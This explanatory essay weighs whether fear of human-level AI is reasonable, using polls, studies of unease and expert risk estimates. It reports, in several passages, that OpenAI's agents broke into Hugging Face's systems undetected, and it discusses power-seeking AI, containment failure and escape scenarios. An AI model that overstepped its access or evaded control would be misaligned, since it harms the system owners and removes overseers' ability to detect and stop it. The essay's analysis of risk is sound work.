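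Software is a good test of the argument because programmers can adopt new tools quickly and face relatively few regulations. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the work into deciding what to make, making it and delivering it. They say AI speeds up the making, but better models alone won't overcome the obstacles to automating the other two.

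One set of figures fits this well. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. A simple model shows how this could happen. If writing code takes up a share s of the work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else stays the same, then releases increase by a factor of

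1 / (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 if s is about 36 per cent. In that case, even instant coding would increase releases by only about 56 per cent. The model is crude, because more activity isn't the same as faster work, and 180 per cent is the top of the range. It also assumes that AI never helps with the rest of the job, which is the assumption most likely to fail as agents learn to plan and test software. Downloads may be harder to increase, since users have limited time for new programs.

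Uptake by firms is also fairly gradual. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. The share would reach 80 per cent in nearly ten years if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or in about seven if it followed the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. Both estimates are rough extrapolations from two numbers. The survey figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm that writes its advertisements with a chatbot may count the same as one that has automated its accounts.

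### Whether AI could speed up its own spread

People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent might be able to do this kind of work itself. In a hospital, for example, it might read the old software, write the connections to a new system, move the records and teach the staff how to use it. If so, AI would do the slow parts of adoption, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that hadn't adapted.

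AI companies already use their own products heavily, but unlike most organisations, they have staff who understand the technology and can change their own procedures. A hospital has to satisfy regulators, protect patients' records and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. AI can draft the paperwork for this, but the hospital's managers still have to decide whether to trust it.

Amodei agrees that laws, habits and slow experiments will hold AI back, so he and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree partly about how far intelligence can get round these obstacles. The figures for software and firms support Narayanan and Kapoor so far, but those figures describe tools that still need much supervision. If uptake and finished output began to rise as quickly as test scores, the normal-technology view would be hard to defend.

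The argument is much less reassuring about accidents and attacks. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face's systems without the company having to adopt them first.

### Floridi's dark room

In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that fear of superintelligent machines is itself a problem. He calls true AI "utterly implausible" and wants people to focus instead on the mistakes they make in designing and using ordinary systems.

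Floridi's example of the state of AI was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. It was supposed to become smarter through conversation, but users sent it abuse and it was soon praising Hitler. Microsoft removed it after 16 hours. He wrote that Tay had worked no better than kitchen paper, absorbing whatever users sent it.

That description was reasonable for Tay but fits later systems poorly. A model that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game, or writes a new proof that software can check, is doing more than absorbing messages. Floridi's claim that true AI is implausible is harder to assess. His examples of true AI include HAL from *2001: A Space Odyssey* and Samantha from *Her*. Current systems can hold conversations rather like Samantha's, but nobody has shown that they have her inner life. If Floridi thinks true AI requires an inner life, his claim may still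 be correct, but machines can do harm without one.

His worry about distraction doesn't depend on whether true AI is possible. Politicians have limited time, and a government that spends it all on extinction may neglect people whom a program has wrongly refused a loan. But the two concerns don't always compete. Independent evaluators and compulsory incident reports would help with both. Tay was also a small example of what the pessimists fear, since Microsoft trained a system to learn from people and got behaviour nobody at the company wanted.

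## Why many people find the prospect unsettling

Many Americans worry about superintelligent machines, although Floridi wanted people to stop. In four 2026 polls about AI wiping out humanity, between 27 and 73 per cent of respondents gave a worried answer. The highest figure is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which pollsters questioned 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes another poll, which the news site Politico commissioned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a third, by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos. The lowest figure is from Jain's *25% of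 voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
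| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | October (published) | Adults on Ipsos's national panel | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The first question is very easy to say yes to, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it. The three autumn polls agree much better if we count only the stronger answers, which come to 38, 37 and 33 per cent. The fourth poll's figure is lower, but the wording may not be the reason, because Jain asked only registered voters and did so before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

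Even the stronger answers may not mean much. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. You would expect people who really believed that everyone was likely to die to rank AI above the cost of living. Perhaps they think extinction is a long way off, or that nothing can be done about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), mentioned the film *Terminator* and then said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

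Poll results also depend heavily on whether people can give a neutral or undecided answer. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 39 per cent said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 per cent a positive one, while the other half were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In the ABC poll, also by Ipsos, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent good, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel, and 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent equally both. The concerned share had been 50 per cent a year earlier, so this general unease began before the summer's attacks.

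People seem to fear other people's use of AI more than AI acting alone. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent said they worried more about autonomous agents. Respondents had to choose between the two, so those in the majority may also have worried about agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, which found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that even more worried about misuse.

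Slowing AI development has wide support. An Associated Press-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". The poll ran from 24 to 28 September, according to Pointer (2026), *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Fewer people support a complete halt. When Politico's pollsters proposed a pause on the grounds that AI is already "good enough", 48 per cent agreed and 31 per cent preferred to continue for its benefits.

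### Whether a feeling tracks danger

The polls show that people are uneasy, but they are poor evidence that people are right to be. Unease is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to feel it when the danger is real. If people would be uneasy about machine intelligence either way, their unease doesn't help us judge whether it is dangerous, though it may be.

The same test works for unease about machines. If people would feel just as uneasy about a harmless machine, their unease is no evidence of danger, but if it would fade once the machine became safer, it deserves more attention. People can be uneasy for several reasons at once, and the result of the test depends on the reason.

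### Losing a special place

In 1950, Turing considered an objection he called "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't. He said that people seldom put it so openly, but that the feeling affects most of those who think about the subject. He wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and preferably that they are necessarily superior. He suspected that intellectuals feel this most strongly because they value thinking more highly than other people do. He thought the argument too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead.

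Arguing that machine intelligence is impossible because it would be dreadful is plainly a mistake, since dreadful things such as floods do happen. But Turing was describing why people find other arguments against machine intelligence attractive. Someone who badly wants it to be impossible will probably examine a supposed proof of its impossibility less carefully.

In *Flesh and Machines*, the roboticist Brooks (2002) links people's resistance to being called machines to the same wish to be special. He thinks that people are machines, which is also the first premise of the emulation argument. In his account, people have already had to give up the beliefs that the Earth is at the centre of the universe and that they are separate from other animals, and accepting that they are machines is another loss of the same kind.

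Brooks also describes how people rank animals, roughly by how much they resemble us. Almost no one is allowed to kill a chimpanzee at will, but an owner may have a healthy dog put down if it is done humanely. If a householder's trap breaks a mouse's spine and leaves it to die over several hours, the police do not get involved. Few people object when fish suffocate on the deck of a boat. Brooks expects that if we came to believe that robots had real emotions, we would begin to move them up this ranking, which is an uncomfortable thought because humans have always been alone at the top.

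Unease at the idea of being a machine is not evidence about the risk from AI. If a nurse read Brooks's book and became convinced that her brain is a machine, no AI system would become more dangerous as a result. Proof that she had an immaterial soul wouldn't stop an AI agent from breaking into her hospital's computers, either.

Unease at no longer being the most capable species is hard to dismiss, because the way humans treat other animals shows what can happen to less capable species. A mouse's fate, for example, depends on what the householder wants. If people fear being at the mercy of something far more capable than they are, the fear is about power, and it would be reasonable for them to feel less of it if the machine were easier to control. This fear is easy to confuse with unease about losing status, particularly in someone who feels both.

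### Machines that seem to have minds

Brooks recounts a visit to his laboratory by Sherry Turkle, a professor long sceptical of claims about AI. A humanoid robot called Cog turned its head to follow her. She was embarrassed to find that this pleased her, and that she was competing with another visitor for its attention. She left shaken that she had behaved "as though in the presence of another being".

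Even people who know how a machine works seem to respond to it as if it were alive. Students who had programmed Kismet, a robot with an expressive face, sometimes worked in the same room while it looked around. When a colleague restarted its vision system remotely, the robot swung both eyes as far as they would go to the right, then left, up and down. The students usually found this unsettling, because they had half taken the robot for alive and it suddenly stopped seeming so. Jim Lynch, who designed the electronics for a robotic doll, once searched the office for a bottle because a prototype on his desk was crying for one, even though he could have switched it off.

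Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner investigated what makes such machines disturbing in *Feeling Robots and Human Zombies* (2012). They distinguished between experience, the ability to feel things such as hunger and fear, and agency, the ability to plan and act. They reported three experiments:

1. People saw a robot either from the front, with its humanlike face, or from behind, with its wiring visible. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving, and were also more inclined to think that it could feel.
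2. People read about a supercomputer that could feel, one that could plan and act, or one that could do neither. The computer that could feel unnerved them most.
3. People read about a man who lacked either feeling or the ability to plan, or about an ordinary man. The man who couldn't feel was the most unnerving.

So people seem to be disturbed when something has feelings that they don't expect it to have, or lacks feelings that they do expect.

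This reaction is a very poor guide to danger. The arguments for catastrophe depend on machines that plan and act, and little or not at all on whether they feel. A computer that felt hungry but couldn't do anything about it would be quite safe, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no humanlike face. However, these were brief reactions to pictures and short descriptions, and someone could find the feeling computer creepier without judging it more dangerous.

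The reaction can also mislead in the other direction. If a doll's crying can make its own designer go to find a bottle, a warm voice can probably make people trust a system they ought to check.

### Work, worth and safety

The fear of losing work is more widespread than the fear of extinction. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. CBS News/YouGov (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and found that the same share expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States. Theusch, the truck driver, can picture self-driving trucks going up and down the interstate 24 hours a day.

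Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck tested how a robot's independence affects such fears in *Can We Control It?* (2017). They showed Americans a video of robots described either as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or as not autonomous. Those told the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to human identity and uniqueness. They were also more opposed to research on robots.

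This seems a sensible response to worries about safety, because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is more dangerous than one that can't. It is less obviously sensible for worries about jobs. A warehouse owner replacing her staff would much prefer robots that do exactly what she tells them, so a robot's obedience doesn't protect anyone's wages. Autonomy might still matter a little, since robots that need no supervision would also replace the supervisors. A disobedient robot may well make people feel less unique, but that doesn't hurt anyone.

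One description therefore raised several fears, although it was good evidence for only one. People may not distinguish between their fears about what machines might do to their income, safety and pride, and a poll question about whether AI is "bad for society" can't distinguish between them either. The answers may also not reflect people's own experience. In the ABC poll, 57 per cent called AI bad for society, but 50 per cent called it good for them personally and 49 per cent bad.

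### Losing control of something nobody fully understands

About eight in ten adults in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The loss of control they have in mind may be undramatic. In the ABC poll, 62 per cent saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, nearly twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction.

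This unease is more likely to reflect real danger, because people who can notice a fault and stop a machine can limit the harm it does. The Straits Times reported that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew of the July attack at first, and someone who became more worried on learning this was responding to relevant evidence.

But feeling out of control is different from being in danger. Many people are nervous on a plane and relaxed in their own car, although the car is far more likely to kill them. It matters more whether someone competent has control, and 74 per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A good test would be whether the public worried less once outside inspectors had shown that they could reliably detect and stop misbehaving agents. If so, its unease would look well founded, but if the worry persisted, the lack of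 control was probably not what bothered people.

Some developers hope that people will lose their fear of AI once they understand it better. The evidence is mixed. In April, Chapman University asked 1,221 American adults how afraid they were of AI harming the political process, and 51.9 per cent said they were afraid or very afraid. Only corrupt officials and a world war ranked higher in the survey. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the survey, puts the figure at 46 per cent among people who use AI at least weekly and 55 per cent among those who never use it. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of daily users were worried about AI in August, compared with half of all Americans. Using a chatbot every day doesn't teach people how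 it works, and neither survey can show that using AI changes how people feel, since fearful people may avoid it.

### Countries, ages and parties

Mengchen Dong and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six jobs: doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker and journalist. *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* found large differences between countries, with average fear highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China. People feared AI more in a job when they thought the job needed qualities, such as warmth or sincerity, that AI couldn't have. The researchers could predict much of the variation in fear from what people in each country expected of someone doing the job and what they thought AI could become.

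Some of the variation in fear between countries may be justified. An AI judge, for example, is a worse prospect in a country without a working court of appeal. But extinction would spare no country, so if people in two countries have the same information and very different levels of fear about it, at least one group has misjudged the risk.

In November the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 18 per cent said definitely justified and 41 per cent more justified than not, while 31 per cent thought them exaggerated. (The newspaper gives the combined share who thought them justified as "over 60 per cent", but its own figures add up to 59.) Among those over 60, 68 per cent called the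 fears justified, compared with 49 per cent of those under 30. An Associated Press-NORC poll found more worry among the young in America, where 70 per cent of adults under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 per cent of those 60 and older. The questions differ, but it seems unlikely that the danger itself explains why the old worry more in Russia and the young worry more in America.

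Political loyalty probably also explains part of the fear. Rutgers University found in late 2024 that 56 per cent of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45 per cent of Republicans. Pointer reports that by September 2026, 76 per cent of Democrats and only 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Both groups saw the same large changes in AI over those two years, but they probably reacted differently when a Republican president took office and opposed slowing AI down.

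### Reassurance has to pass the same test

People who dismiss the prospect of human-level machine intelligence may have hidden motives, just as people who fear it may. A professor who has built her life on being clever may find it comforting to believe that no machine could ever do her job, whether or not that is true. This feeling is behind Turing's "heads in the sand" objection, and it can lead to either dread or denial. Denial is more dangerous if the risk is real, because people who are sure that such a machine can't exist won't prepare for it.

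Money can also bias people's beliefs about the dangers. An investor whose savings are in AI shares has a motive to believe the dangers are exaggerated, whether or not they are. Reassurance from a company deserves the same suspicion unless outsiders can check the tests behind it. Warnings can be profitable too. In the Politico poll, 26 per cent thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction are trying to make their products look powerful or important, while about half thought they meant it.

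A person may feel calm because she has used a chatbot every day for two years without harm. Her experience is decent evidence about that chatbot, but much weaker evidence about a more capable system that can act for weeks without supervision, and she would feel just as calm the day before such a system did something terrible.

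## How to tell whether the fear is reasonable

Whether fear of human-level machines is reasonable depends on how dangerous they are likely to be. Estimates range from less than a 0.5% chance of human extinction this century to more than a 10% chance within a decade.

### What makes fear fitting

Philosophers of emotion call a fear fitting if its object is dangerous. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. On their account, fear of a toy snake has the wrong shape, because the toy isn't dangerous. Terror of a wasp usually has the wrong size, because a wasp can hurt you but probably not much. The chance of harm matters as well as its severity. A meteorite could kill you in your garden, but the chance is so small that it would be odd to stay indoors for fear of one.

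Danger is a risk of harm, whether or not the harm happens. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Someone who survives Russian roulette was still in danger, so it was reasonable to be afraid. For the same reason, ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove that today's fear was unreasonable.

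Whether a fear is fitting is a separate question from whether it is useful. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he couldn't do anything to control AI, may gain nothing by worrying, but that doesn't affect how dangerous AI is. D'Arms and Jacobson describe a similar mistake, the "moralistic fallacy", in which someone concludes that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be morally wrong to feel it. An exaggerated fear can also be useful, for example if it makes an engineer check her work twice.

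Precaution doesn't require fear. People insure their houses without being afraid of fire, and a government can inspect AI companies without being afraid of AI. So someone who feels calm about AI still has to decide which precautions are worth taking.

### The numbers people give

The most quoted figure comes from surveys by AI Impacts, which ask researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 surveys and 10 per cent in the latest, from December 2024. The average rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 to 18.3 per cent. Portfolio reports that 51 per cent of respondents, across three versions of the question, gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The median would have been lower if a few more respondents had answered 5 per cent.

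People often misquote the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described it as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed the question. Framing can change people's answers. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X".

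The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event began. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried about it than most.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has newer figures, from May and June 2026. The institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 5 per cent by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100.

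Joseph Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, broke the problem into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and considered the period up to 2070:

1. People can affordably build very capable AI systems that make and carry out plans (65 per cent).
2. They have strong incentives to do so (80 per cent).
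3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use (40 per cent).
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage (65 per cent).
5. Humans permanently lose nearly all their power as a result (40 per cent).
6. This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95 per cent).

Multiplied together, Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps come to about 5 per cent. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Expecting the technology sooner can't alone explain the increase, because even certainty about the first step would have raised the total to only 7.9 per cent.

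Other researchers just give a number. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The newspaper's summary uses the phrase "this decade", which would leave about four years. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

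*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The Russian edition of the business magazine Inc. gives his estimates as 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. A steady 4 per cent a year would come to only 11.5 per cent over three years, so he must expect the yearly risk to grow.

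The latest AI Impacts median, the expert panel's figure for rapid progress, Carlsmith's revised estimate and Hubinger's are all around 10 per cent, but this is mostly a coincidence because they are for four different outcomes over different periods.

### Why experts and superforecasters did not converge

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. They made forecasts alone, then spent months exchanging arguments in teams, with prizes for good forecasts and persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

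The institute later brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' median stayed close to 0.1 per cent. Each side could describe the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The two groups also mostly agreed about what would happen in the next few years, so there was little early evidence that could change anyone's mind.

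Much of the disagreement was over where to start. Sceptics tended to start from how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity, and wanted very strong evidence before raising their estimate of the risk by much. The worried group started from the unprecedented prospect of machines more capable than people, and asked what would keep people in charge.

The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reasons like the sceptics. He calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, and says that people who expect an intelligence explosion have to explain how it would produce new concepts and sustain itself. He compares such an explosion to making a living cell from simple chemicals, which biologists have failed to do after seventy years of work on the separate parts. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure of an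 explosion, but a weaker reply to someone who gives catastrophe a 10 per cent chance, since that person already thinks it probably won't happen.

The superforecasters' record on AI doesn't settle the argument either. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard by then. But when the institute checked the early results, it found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of extinction risk.

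The order is reversed for smaller disasters, which superforecasters thought more likely than experts did. In the 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. Some forecasters expected such events to prompt protective laws before anything worse happened, so a person can expect serious accidents and still think extinction very unlikely.

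### A worked calculation

A shorter version of Carlsmith's method uses three probabilities: that human-level AI arrives by 2050, that its aims then go badly wrong, and that people then fail to contain it. The values below are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | Human-level AI by 2050 | Aims go badly wrong | Containment fails | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
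| Low, but arrival more likely | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9% |
| Low, but aims worse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5% |
| Low, but containment worse | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| High | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% |

The high result is 45 times the low one. Arrival contributes a factor of only 1.8, while aims and containment contribute a factor of five each. Someone who gives arrival an even chance can at most double the result by becoming certain of it. In this example, people who disagree about the danger should therefore spend more time on aims and containment than on dates, the subject of most public argument. Arrival would matter most to someone who thought human-level AI almost impossible, because a probability of arrival close to zero makes the result tiny whatever the other two numbers are.

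Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can produce a figure that is too low. Ten steps at 80 per cent each come to 11 per cent, and almost any event looks unlikely if you divide its history into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step 99 per cent, and forget that the later steps may be much more likely if the early ones have happened. They also leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

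Multiplying the average chances of several steps understates the risk when the same uncertainty raises or lowers them all together. Suppose the machine exists, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the machine's aims go wrong half the time and containment then fails half the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. If it is easy, each happens one time in ten, so the chance is 1 per cent. The overall chance is the average of the two, 13 per cent. Averaging each step first and then multiplying gives 0.3 times 0.3, or only 9 per cent.

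The opposite error is to trust a vivid story without breaking it into steps. A detailed account of how a machine escapes, recruits helpers and releases a virus can feel more likely than the claim that it escapes, although each added detail makes the story less likely.

The calculation also leaves out anything that happens after 2050, deliberate misuse, a gradual loss of influence, and damage by systems below human level. Adding a separate 5 per cent chance of catastrophe through misuse would raise the low case from 0.5 to about 5.5 per cent. The calculation also omits the benefits of AI, which might include helping to prevent other catastrophes.

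### How strong the fear should be

These estimates can be compared with ordinary risks. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' figure is about 1 in 20,000 a year, roughly twice the average risk of dying on Britain's roads. The AI experts' figure is about 1 in 2,600 a year, and Hubinger's is about 1 in 100.

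If the superforecasters are right, a person worried only about her own life has reason to fear AI about as much as traffic, which for most people means being careful without worrying much. If Hubinger is right, AI is the greatest threat to the life of almost every healthy adult under 50. For comparison, an American aged 40 has roughly a 3 per cent chance of dying from all other causes in the next ten years.

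Extinction, unlike road accidents, would kill everyone. Someone who cares about her children, her country or whether there will be people in 200 years has reason to fear it more than an equal risk to herself alone.

### Whether tiny chances can justify anything

Some critics compare the argument for worrying about AI to a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an enormous reward. However unlikely Pascal thinks this is, the mugger can promise a reward so large that the expected gain exceeds the value of the wallet. To these critics, people who fear AI seem to be falling for the same trick if they think a tiny chance of extinction can justify any sacrifice.

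The estimates aren't tiny, however. A passenger who refused to board a plane with a 1 in 200 chance of crashing wouldn't be giving undue weight to a tiny probability. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the If Anyone Builds It website that even someone who put the chance of catastrophe at fifty-fifty would have more than enough reason for an aggressive international response. Critics can dispute that number, but an argument based on it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

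The objection works against some arguments about future generations. If there could be 10²⁰ people in the future, reducing the chance of extinction by one part in 10¹⁵ would save 100,000 lives on average, so a donor might conclude that she should fund a workshop on AI instead of a hospital. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or even tell whether the workshop would make extinction more or less likely. Fear of AI doesn't depend on such calculations, because extinction would also kill the people alive now, who number about 8.3 billion.

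### Whether the numbers mean anything

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she says in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Hubinger's estimate does badly by this standard. He puts the chance that everyone will still be alive in ten years at nearly 90%, so that outcome would hardly count against him.

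Some parts of the argument are easier to check than others. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks in AI research were mostly right. This is a reason to take their views on the pace of progress seriously, but it gives little support to their views on extinction.

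Other parts depend on knowledge from outside AI. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that a machine with a design for a deadly virus could make it only by getting the order, temperature and surroundings of every step right. Biologists can judge such obstacles better than AI researchers, so their judgement should affect the estimate for containment.

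A minister who decides not to pay for AI inspections because the risk is unknowable is acting as if the risk were small. It is better to treat the estimates as rough opinions and prefer measures that would make sense across most of the range. No one can estimate the risk precisely enough to justify a policy that is sensible at 10 per cent but absurd at 5.

### Whether distant fears crowd out present harms

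Floridi thinks people who worry about superintelligent machines are neglecting the mistakes people make with ordinary systems. He compares the future of AI to a dark room, where you could panic about monsters or turn on the light to avoid bumping into the furniture.

In experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether the fear that AI will destroy humanity distracts people from the harm it does now. Reading that AI might destroy humanity made people more worried about that, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. AI researchers don't seem to neglect present harms either. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while under half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

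These answers show what people care about, but not what governments do with limited time and money. But investigating the fear, for example by letting outsiders inspect AI companies, would reveal both real dangers and harmless things mistaken for dangers.

### What people have asked for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. It begins with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better, and warns that companies believe they may be close to automating AI research.

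The signatories asked the American government to support work with other countries on the technical tools and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The Los Angeles Times less accurately described this as a call for a global slowdown.

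They asked a government because companies would find it hard to slow down alone. Suppose two companies would rather both develop AI slowly than both race. Each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement could solve it only if each company could check that the other was keeping its word, which is one reason to develop the tools first.

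Asking for a way to slow or halt AI development makes sense even for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 per cent, because building one sacrifices much less than stopping. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules. That would sacrifice more if the danger turned out to be small, so supporting the bill requires a higher estimate of the risk or more confidence in the estimate.

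AI researchers disagree about how fast AI should advance. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent preferred faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent preferred slower. In October 2026, nearly 40 per cent of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. The two surveys' samples are too different to show a trend. The Straits Times reports that 55 per cent of Americans polled by Reuters/Ipsos in September said a slowdown would be good.

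### The costs of too much fear and too little

Too much fear can kill people. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year. Similarly, if fear of AI led to a needless pause in its development, patients could die waiting for treatments that the pause delayed.

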